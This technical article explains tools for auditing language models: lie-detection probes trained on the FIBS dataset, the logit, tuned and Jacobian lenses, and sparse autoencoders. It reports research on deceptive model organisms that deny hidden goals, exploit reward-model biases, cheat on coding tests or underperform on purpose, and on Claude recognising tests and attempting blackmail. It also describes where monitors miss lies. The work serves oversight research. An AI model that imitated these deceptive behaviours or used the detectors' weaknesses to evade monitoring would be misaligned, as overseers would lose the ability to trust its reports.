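In December 2025, Anthropic ran a similar probe on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier built from a small language model, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic using their combined scores. Combining them helped because the probe and the classifier had tended to make different mistakes in earlier tests. Kramár and colleagues likewise got a lower error by sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using a probe or Flash alone, although their margins of error were wide.

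### What a multilayer perceptron can separate

Pooling and joining layers combine more activations, but a linear probe still responds to each number in proportion. Some patterns need a nonlinear function. Suppose a model has answered a question, and the user then asks, "Did you answer truthfully?" Whether the reply is a lie depends on the first answer and the reply together:

| First answer | Reply | x₁ (first answer was a lie) | x₂ (reply is "No") | Is the reply a lie? |
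|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | 0 | 0 | No |
| Honest | No | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Lie | No | 1 | 1 | No |

This pattern, in which exactly one of two conditions holds, is called exclusive-or. No linear probe on x₁ and x₂ can reproduce it. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, the two lies require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two honest replies require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, contradicting the first sum. Of the 16 ways to label these four points, a line can separate all except exclusive-or and its reverse.

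A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a layer of simple nonlinear units between the input and the score. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU. Two units are enough for exclusive-or:

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The score is 1 for both lies and 0 for both honest replies.

A linear probe can still detect the lies if the model has combined the two facts and represents the result along a separate direction. An MLP probe can also succeed when the activation contains only the separate facts. Its success is therefore harder to interpret, because the probe may have computed something that the model did not.

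An MLP probe with 256 hidden units on activations of width 8,192 has about 2.1 million parameters, compared with 8,193 for a linear probe. The additional capacity makes it easier to memorise labels, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed, so an MLP probe generally needs more examples before its extra flexibility helps.

### Training on 163,016 transcripts

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, published *Telling FIBS*, which tested how far more data and larger probes could improve lie detection. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts called Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS). Half end with what they call a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes to be false. In nearly all of them, common knowledge or something earlier in the transcript settles what is true, so the same labels apply to any competent model that processes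 the text.

The transcripts fall into 28 families that differ in topic or format. For about 76% of them, the researchers took examples from existing datasets and added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". These transcripts include all four combinations of honest and dishonest first answers and replies, so the labels follow the exclusive-or pattern. In another 18%, models played deception games, acted under pressure to lie or continued a conversation in which the assistant had behaved badly. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting a tool's output. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Most of the transcripts are artificial, and only 5.5% contain a model's reasoning.

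The team trained four probes for each model they studied. All four use six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

| Probe | Positions | How it combines layers | Parameters at width 8,192 | AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Last token | Averages six linear probes | 49,158 | 0.925 |
| MLPEnsemble | Last token | Averages six MLP probes | 12,585,990 | 0.956 |
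| EFC | Final user and assistant turns | Joins the activations | 6,324,609 | 0.997 |
| Axial | Final user and assistant turns | Learned attention | 8,396,545 | 0.998 |

The AUROC figures are for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. For the two ensembles, the figure given is the mean AUROC of the six single-layer probes, and the probes' averaged output may score higher.

The early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe joins the activations from the six layers at each token and reduces them to 64 numbers. It then computes the mean of each number over all tokens and the covariance, which measures how the numbers vary together. A linear classifier uses the means and 256 features derived from the covariance. Shuffling the activations among the tokens would not change the result.

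The axial probe is a small transformer that takes activations as its input. It first reduces each activation to 256 numbers. Each of its four blocks then mixes information across tokens within each layer and across layers at each token. For 100 tokens and six layers, this design compares 63,600 pairs of activations, while attention among all 600 activations at once would compare 360,000.

The axial and EFC probes, which use many tokens, scored almost perfectly on held-out transcripts from the same 28 families as the training data. Their advantage was smaller on new kinds of data. The best FIBS probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two benchmarks of sabotage by AI agents, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions. For most of the larger models, all four probe designs scored within 0.05 of one another on SHADE-Arena.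 Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.98 for the axial and EFC probes, 0.94 for MLPEnsemble and 0.89 for LinearEnsemble. The axial and EFC probes differ from the ensembles in both the tokens they use and how they combine layers, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference helped.

The researchers trained probes for three large models on 3,000, 6,000, 15,000, 39,000 and 152,980 transcripts and tested them on SHADE-Arena. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set still raised the AUROC for all 12 combinations of model and probe, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of them. Ten of the gains were 0.01 or less, but even a small gain can remove a sizeable share of the remaining errors when the AUROC is close to 1.

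The two larger gains were both on Kimi K3, where the axial probe improved by 0.026 and MLPEnsemble by 0.175, while LinearEnsemble gained only 0.007. This fits the expectation that MLPs need more examples, but the training settings may also have contributed. The researchers had tuned those settings on another model, and the settings suited MLPEnsemble less well on Kimi K3.

Variety in the dataset made little difference, although the researchers emphasized it. Changing the number of families the transcripts came from moved the average AUROC by at most 0.015 when the total was fixed at 15,000 transcripts, and by at most 0.005 at 39,000. Cunningham and colleagues, who trained a linear probe for a single subject, found no benefit from using more than about a quarter of their data.

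### Asking a follow-up question

In most of these tests, the researchers added a user message such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and wrote the assistant's reply themselves, instead of applying the probe to the model's original answer. They ran the text once with "Yes." as the reply and once with "No.", and subtracted one probe score from the other. This contrast score is unaffected by anything in the context that raises or lowers both scores equally.

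The procedure needs only activations, but the interface must let researchers supply the assistant's messages as well as the user's. Training the probes has the same requirement, since other models or the researchers' own scripts produced nearly all the FIBS transcripts.

Asking the model a follow-up question may also provide some of the benefit of a larger probe. To process the question, the model has to draw on what it said earlier, which can gather information from across the transcript at the last token. The wording of the question matters most for weak models. On SHADE-Arena, changing the wording moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by no more than 0.06 on those with at least 9 billion parameters.

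### Can probes detect denials of a hidden goal?

A harder test is detecting a lie that nothing in the transcript exposes. For example, two models may deny having a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them is telling the truth. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a particular fault.

For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 such models at the UK AI Security Institute. One believes the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers tested two kinds of probe, each on a single layer. The first, based on earlier work at Apollo Research, averages its score over the model's answer. The second, called Did-You-Lie, uses the model's yes-or-no reply to a question about whether it lied.

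Both probes worked much better on ordinary models that had been told to lie than on the trained organisms. On the organisms, the median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 for the Apollo probe and from 0.87 to 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Did-You-Lie. The Apollo probe's accuracy was near chance even though its AUROC was well above chance, partly because its threshold no longer suited the scores. The researchers had set that threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

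Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these organisms and added one of their own, bird-labs, which recommends a fictional cloud company when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, and denies doing so. They trained a new set of probes on each organism's activations. The table shows results for the axial probe with a follow-up question and with the organism's written reasoning removed.

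| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Model's own reply, AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company (bird-labs) | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids helping with things that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
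| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Does badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The paper's headline AUROC of up to 0.997 is for bird-labs, the organism its own team made. On the other seven organisms, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe detected a median of 40% of the lies across all eight organisms.

The column for the model's own reply is a baseline that uses no activations. It measures how much more likely the model is to admit lying than to deny it. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. Someone with access to output probabilities but not activations could therefore have done about as well overall, although the probe was better on some organisms.

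The bird-labs result still has a useful control. When the system prompt marks the user as a free customer, the organism behaves like the original model and has no goal to hide. The probe flagged only 2% of its denials to free customers but 94% of those to business customers, so it was responding to something other than the wording of the denial. An auditor who tested only the free version would have found nothing.

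With a follow-up question, the larger designs had almost no advantage on these denials. The median AUROC was 0.90 for LinearEnsemble, 0.89 for MLPEnsemble, 0.90 for EFC and 0.91 for the axial probe. The design mattered more without a follow-up question. On the seven older organisms, with the reasoning left in the text, the axial probe reached a median of 0.94, while single-layer linear probes trained on the same data reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer.

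### How much of the dispute do the new data settle?

The comparison without a follow-up question is closest to the test by Cooney and colleagues, whose Did-You-Lie probe had a median of 0.75. The FIBS team estimates that the axial probe's design accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 improvement. The rest comes from differences the team did not separate, including the training data, the test questions and the use of only one of the two original base models. The improvement also varied between organisms. On the one that underperforms at maths, the axial probe scored 0.70, slightly below the earlier probe's 0.74.

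The new results show that probes can score higher than Cooney and colleagues reported. Cooney and colleagues had suggested that probes spanning several layers might do better. But their main conclusion, that lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, also applies to the new probes, because they miss many lies at a low false-alarm rate.

More data does not solve the problem of knowing when a model is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own. A model trained to deny a goal may believe the denial, or may have learned the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues point out that to prove a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already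 have some way to detect the lie, so they can only test detectors on lies that are detectable in some way.

They dealt with this by keeping only lies for which the organism's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and they also checked whether the belief influenced unrelated tasks. On the newer Qwen model, the two organisms built to assume a gender acted on that assumption in 78% of new situations where it was relevant. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by detecting knowing falsehoods, regardless of whether the model intends to deceive. For most of their training data, the text determines what the model should believe. For hidden goals, they too rely on the organism's training and its written reasoning.

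The organism that underperforms at maths shows how the circularity can return. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe failed because this organism may not believe it has the goal when asked about it in isolation. When they placed an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation may be right, but the example also puts evidence of the falsehood into the text, which makes the test easier. If a missed lie can count as evidence that the model wasn't lying, the test can no longer show that the probe is wrong.

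Their test with multiple-choice questions has more reliable labels. The researchers asked a model each question ten times and kept it only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer. The model's behaviour showed whether it had abandoned its earlier answer, so the labels didn't depend on its activations or a hidden goal. The axial probe scored close to 1 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, but so did the model's own reply.

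Another objection is that falsehood may have no single direction. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Natarajan and colleagues (2026) and Boxo and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. Suppose one kind of lie shifts activations by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1). A probe fitted only on the first kind has the direction (1, 0) and doesn't respond to the second. A linear probe fitted on both can use (1, 1), but it registers only 71% of the length of each shift. With 28 kinds of lie at right angles to one another, it would register 19%, and ordinary variation could easily hide the signal.

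The FIBS results are compatible with this picture but don't test it directly. Linear probes separated the held-out transcripts less well than the larger designs, as they would if the 28 families lay along different directions, but the linear probes also used fewer tokens. On hidden goals, a single direction per layer did as well as the axial probe once the researchers added a follow-up question, possibly because the question turns many kinds of lie into one kind, a false statement about the model's own honesty. A probe could then work well on the replies even if the original lies shared no direction.

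## What do the logit lens and its successors show?

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can look at the highest-scoring tokens without deciding beforehand what to search for, whereas a probe detects only the property they fitted it to detect. But an intermediate activation has not yet passed through the remaining layers, and lenses differ in how they compensate for this. The method of compensation affects what a lens reveals and whether researchers can build it with read access alone.

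### Reading an activation as if it were final

An activation from the middle of the model is the final activation minus the updates that later layers will add. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, ignores those updates. It applies the model's last step directly to the activation after layer ℓ:

logit lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(U · norm(h(ℓ)))

Suppose a model has a width of 2, a vocabulary of three tokens and normalisation factors of 1. The prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Halfway through the model, the activation at the last token is (7, 1). The root mean square of its entries is √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5, so the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2). The later layers add (−6, 6), which makes the final activation (1, 7) and its normalised vector (0.2, 1.4).

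| Token | Row of U | Logit halfway | Probability halfway | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (2, 0) | 2.8 | 0.718 | 0.4 | 0.065 |
| eight | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.065 | 2.8 | 0.718 |
| the | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 0.216 | 1.6 | 0.216 |

In an invented example, a model answers "eight", but the logit lens ranks "spider" first halfway through the model's layers. The lens has exposed a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

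### When an interface gives away the unembedding matrix

This calculation also needs the matrix U and the normalisation factors, which the developer normally has to supply. However, a researcher can work out U if an interface returns both final activations and log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Let n be the final activation divided by its root mean square, which the researcher can calculate. Let W be the matrix U with each column multiplied by the matching normalisation factor. The log-probability of token k is then

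log p(k) = W(k) · n − c

where W(k) is the row for token k, and c is the same for every token at that position. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token r removes c:

log p(k) − log p(r) = (W(k) − W(r)) · n

The researcher knows the left side and n, so each position gives one linear equation for the d entries of W(k) − W(r). If the final activations at d positions are linearly independent, the equations from those positions determine the entries for every token.

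For example, suppose two prompts produced the final activations (7, 1) and (1, 7). The log-probability of "spider" minus that of "the" would be 1.2 for the first prompt and −1.2 for the second. The equations 1.4a + 0.2b = 1.2 and 0.2a + 1.4b = −1.2 have the solution (1, −1), which is the difference between the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1).

The reference row W(r) remains unknown, but the researcher can set it to zero and get the same lens readings as with the true matrix. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the logits at a position by the same amount, and softmax cancels the change.

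For the hypothetical model of width 8,192, seventeen 500-token prompts contain enough positions, although more would help average out rounding errors. The method fails for most tokens if the interface returns only the top few log-probabilities, and the equations become nonlinear if the model caps its logits before softmax. Otherwise, a developer who returns both kinds of output has little reason to withhold the matrix.

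### How reliable is the logit lens?

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several newer models. On a sample text, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token.

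They also measured the lens's bias towards particular words by averaging the probability it gave each token over a large sample of text and comparing the result with the model's own average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages had a KL divergence of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word near the top of a logit-lens reading may therefore rank highly whatever the text is about, so researchers should compare each reading with the average one.

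The logit lens is biased partly because the updates from later layers do not average to zero. Different layers can also represent the same feature along different directions, so the unembedding matrix may decode an early layer's activations incorrectly.

These results are from 2023, on models that are now old. The lens did better on a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found it very useful in practice, though less reliable in earlier layers. On a prompt that leads to "red" by way of "Mars", it listed both words in the later layers, but less than 58% of the way through the model it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

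### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to transform the activation before applying the logit lens:

tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = logit lens(A h(ℓ) + b)

Each layer has its own d × d matrix A and vector b. Training adjusts them to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q.

Training a tuned lens uses gradients, but it does not need gradient access to the model. At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to the lens's logits is q − p, where the target p is computed from the final activation and U. The fitting program multiplies this derivative by the transpose of U, passes it back through the normalisation and uses the result to adjust A and b. The activation h(ℓ) is a fixed input, so no derivative passes through the model's layers. A researcher who has U and the normalisation factors can therefore train a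 tuned lens for a model with only read access to its activations.

In the original recipe, A starts as the identity matrix, and training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million in total. Belrose and colleagues could train the lenses for a whole model in under an hour on eight A40 GPUs. For someone working through an interface, obtaining that many activations may be harder than fitting the lens.

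Someone without U could train a new matrix for each layer that maps activations directly to tokens. For a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, each matrix would have 819 million entries, whereas A has 67 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new matrix took considerably longer and often gave worse predictions.

The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens on all the models tested, and with much less bias. It also transferred to a fine-tuned model. A lens fitted on LLaMA 13B and combined with the unembedding matrix of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, did about as well on conversations as a lens fitted on Vicuna itself. On text resembling LLaMA's training data, its KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna lens's.

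This suggests that researchers might not have to refit a lens after every model update. But the evidence comes from one pair of models in 2023, and developers now often do much more training after pretraining.

### Does the lens depend on what the model uses?

A lens could predict the output from features that the model does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the direction whose removal most changed the lens's output, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the activation's component along it to the average over the dataset. They removed the same directions from the activations while the model ran and measured how much the model's output changed.

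At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. A researcher with read access could repeat the search for directions, which uses only the lens and recorded activations, but removing them from the running model requires write access.

The test supports the claim that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses, but it does not show that the words in a reading correspond to steps in the model's computation. In the two-number example, a tuned lens could learn to swap the activation's two entries, turning (7, 1) into (1, 7). It would then predict "eight" halfway through the model, which matches the final output perfectly but hides "spider".

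Gurnee and colleagues observed this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt about Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. In the first third of the layers, A was almost the identity matrix, and nearly all the difference from the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. A lens's predictions in early layers can therefore improve without it extracting anything more from the activation, for example by learning which words are common.

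In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) found that a tuned lens revealed the abstract computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the logit lens did. Oskin built his transformers from components designed to be easy to interpret, so the result may not extend to ordinary models.

### Fitting a map on activations alone

Din and colleagues proposed a cheaper kind of map in 2023. It predicts the final activation h(L) instead of the final probabilities, by choosing A to minimise

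Σ ‖h(L) − A h(ℓ)‖², summed over positions

This is ordinary linear regression, and it has a direct solution:

A = [Σ h(L) h(ℓ)ᵀ] [Σ h(ℓ) h(ℓ)ᵀ]⁻¹

The calculation needs no repeated training steps and no unembedding matrix U, which is needed only to turn A h(ℓ) into words. The researcher can add each position's contribution to the two sums and then discard its activations.

The sample must contain many more than d positions, because with d or fewer the map can reproduce every final activation exactly, much as a linear probe can reproduce random labels. Squared error gives most weight to the entries that vary most, and Belrose and colleagues note that a few high-variance entries often dominate activations. A map could therefore have a small total error and still rank the wrong words first. Because the map learns whatever predicts the final activation, it may also skip intermediate steps.

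### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures the effects of an activation instead of predicting the output from it. For a small change to an activation at position t, they calculated the resulting change in the final activation at the same position or a later one, t′. The answer is a Jacobian, a d × d matrix of derivatives. They averaged these matrices over positions and texts to get one matrix for each layer:

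J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the method reduces to the logit lens. Averaging over many texts shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later, rather than its effect in one context.

Unlike a fitted map, the J-lens gives no weight to an activation entry that predicts a word's final score but doesn't affect it. Suppose the score is x + c, where x is an entry in the current activation and attention later adds c from an earlier position. Another entry, y, usually equals c, but no later layer uses it. A map fitted to predict the score gives both x and y a weight close to 1. The Jacobian gives y a weight of 0, because changing y would not change the score.

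The researchers built the lens from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Each text requires a forward pass through the model and a backward pass for every number in the final activation. For a model with a width of 8,192, that is about 8.2 million backward passes, although the program can run them in batches. In their tests, the J-lens beat the other two lenses with only ten texts, which would reduce the total to about 82,000.

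Someone with only read access cannot do this, but the developer could supply the finished matrices. Using them adds one matrix multiplication per layer to the logit lens.

### What did the Jacobian lens find?

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often each lens listed that concept among its top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and associations, but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. The tuned lens did worst overall and found almost none of the concepts in two sets.

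The ranking reversed when they compared each lens's output with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens came closest, and the J-lens was furthest away. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding when a model settles on its answer, and the J-lens for finding how it reaches that answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the concepts by changing activations. On the prompt about web-spinning animals, replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions. Removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept in two-step questions changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

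The six sets are easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to spot that word in lists from every layer and position. The test also did not measure how often those lists suggest a wrong explanation.

Experiments on models with hidden faults come closer to an auditor's task. Marks and colleagues had trained one model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to conceal this aim. The J-lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens at the start of the model's answers, even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". It ranked neither word that high in a version of the model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither word in the faulty model. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the aim when they chose which words to count.

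Another model had learned to cheat on coding tests. On ordinary programming requests, its J-lens readings included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a normal model's readings contained almost no such words. However, these words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect the subject of those documents rather than an intention to deceive.

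The lens has also been used to study whether models recognise tests. In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens output while Sonnet 4.5 was still processing the prompt. Removing the directions for these and related words reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested, from 71% to 3%, and increased attempted blackmail from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that the directions affected behaviour, but getting it required write access.

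### Words that appear but go unused, and words that never appear

A word can appear in a J-lens reading without affecting how the model does its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the readings at similar rates across all four. When they replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A researcher with only read access would have seen "Spanish" in all four tasks, without knowing which ones depended on it.

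Conversely, a model can use information that does not appear in the readings. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at roughly the right width, which requires some record of their length, but numbers appeared in the J-lens readings only when the researchers asked how long the lines were. In the layers where the lens works, the directions it finds account for no more than 10% of the variation in activations. The absence of a suspicious word in the readings is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

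Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers do not know whether those layers lack concepts the model could put into words, or contain such concepts but the lens fails to detect them.

The lens also shows only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. A long list of words can exaggerate how much the model is representing. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that many of the roughly 25 words active at once may describe a single object or scene. For example, after the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readings already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

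### Replications on open models

*JLence*, an unreviewed personal project on GitHub, rebuilt the J-lens for four open models. One test was to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.

| Model | Rank of "Paris" with the J-lens | Layer at which the logit lens stops giving noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Top 5 in layers 7–13 | About 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | About 90th in layers 7–8 | About 18 |
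| Qwen2.5-7B | About 10th to 60th in layers 8–10 | About 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | First by layer 25 | 31 |

"Paris" is both the answer and a word closely associated with the Eiffel Tower, so its early appearance does not prove that the models reasoned in two steps. Gemma-2-9B provides better evidence, because "France" ranked just behind "Paris".

A second test counted how often each lens's top token matched the model's own next token. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did at least as well as the J-lens. In layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. On Claude, however, the J-lens had been the worst of the three lenses at predicting the output.

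The project reproduced five of the six findings it tested, but not the distinction between tasks that depend on J-lens directions and tasks that do not. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" also made the open models continue the passage in French. The project suggests that the distinction emerges only in much larger models, but it also used a simpler method to isolate the directions.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tried the web-spinning prompt on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. In this single example, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 with the J-lens, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, as part of the commentary that Anthropic invited.

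### A lens for whole words that needs only activations

Gurnee and colleagues also developed a "template lens" for words of more than one token. They intended it as an extension of the J-lens, but it is also useful for researchers with only read access, because building it requires neither gradients nor U.

For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each passage and averaged the activations for word w to get μ(w). The direction for that word is

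t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and λ is a small constant. To read a new activation, the researcher takes its dot product with each t(w).

This is a mean-difference probe for every word, corrected to give less weight to directions in which activations vary anyway, as logistic regression did in the earlier example with eight texts.

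The template lens resembles the J-lens because of a result called Stein's lemma. If x has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then for a smooth function g,

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The right side can be computed from recorded values of x and g(x) alone, without the gradients that the left side requires. If x is an activation and g(x) is the probability that the next word is w, the left side is roughly what the J-lens measures for that word. The right side points in the same direction as t(w) when λ is negligible. If we subtract the means and apply the lemma to every number in the final activation, we get the least-squares map.

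If these assumptions held, researchers could estimate average gradients at a position from recorded activations alone. But activations are not Gaussian, and the output also depends on other positions, as the score x + c does in the earlier example. The regression then gives weight to y even though the model does not use it.

On 126 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the template lens's success rate stayed roughly constant as the intermediate word grew from one token to four, while the J-lens's fell sharply. The template lens returned "blackmail" where the J-lens returned "black". For single-token words, it was slightly less successful than the J-lens.

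It also shares some of the tuned lens's faults. It sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, and a few words ranked highly in many readings where they were irrelevant. At the final layer, its top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time.

Each word takes a few hundred forward passes. At 300 per word, the full vocabulary would require 3.8 million passes, but an auditor could cover 50 words, such as "blackmail" and "sabotage", with 15,000. The auditor would then have to choose the words in advance, which gives up much of a lens's advantage over a probe.

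## What does a supplied sparse autoencoder add?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or even a million. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and another language model usually writes a short description of it, such as "mentions of living rooms". A researcher with a finished SAE can get a list of candidate concepts from a single activation, without labelling texts or choosing words in advance. SAEs are more promising for finding unexpected concepts than for detecting known ones, for which an ordinary probe usually works as well or better.

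### Encoding an activation

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible from a few latents is meant to recover these directions, and it requires no labels.

To use a finished SAE, the researcher subtracts a bias vector b from the activation h and multiplies the result by the encoder matrix W, which has one row of d numbers per latent. Adding a constant cᵢ for each latent gives its score:

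aᵢ = Wᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ

The SAE then sets most of the scores to zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the paper on a large open collection of SAEs from Google, describe two common rules for this:

TopK: zᵢ = max(aᵢ, 0) if aᵢ is among the k highest scores, otherwise 0

JumpReLU: zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

The latents with a nonzero zᵢ are active, and the researcher looks up their descriptions. Each latent works much like a linear probe, except that nobody chose what it should detect. To rebuild the activation, the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction dᵢ by zᵢ and adds the bias:

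ĥ = b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Suppose a model has width 2 and an SAE has four latents, with b = (1, 1) and every cᵢ = 0. The activation h is (4, 5), so h − b is (3, 4).

| Latent | Encoder row and decoder direction | Threshold θ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | 1 | −3 |

TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU both keep only latent 3. The reconstruction is (1, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 5), which is exact. For a weaker activation such as (1.6, 1.8), latent 3 scores only 1. TopK still keeps it, while JumpReLU keeps nothing.

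### What has to match

An SAE works only on activations from the same model version, layer and exact point within the layer as those it was trained on. For each layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. An interface that returns only the residual stream can't supply the inputs for the attention-output and MLP-output SAEs.

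Layer numbers are easy to misread. McDougall and colleagues count from zero, so their residual-stream SAE for "layer 20" takes the activation after the 21st layer, or h(21) in the notation used here. The download page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* gives "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" as an example SAE identifier, which refers to the residual stream before block 8, or h(8).

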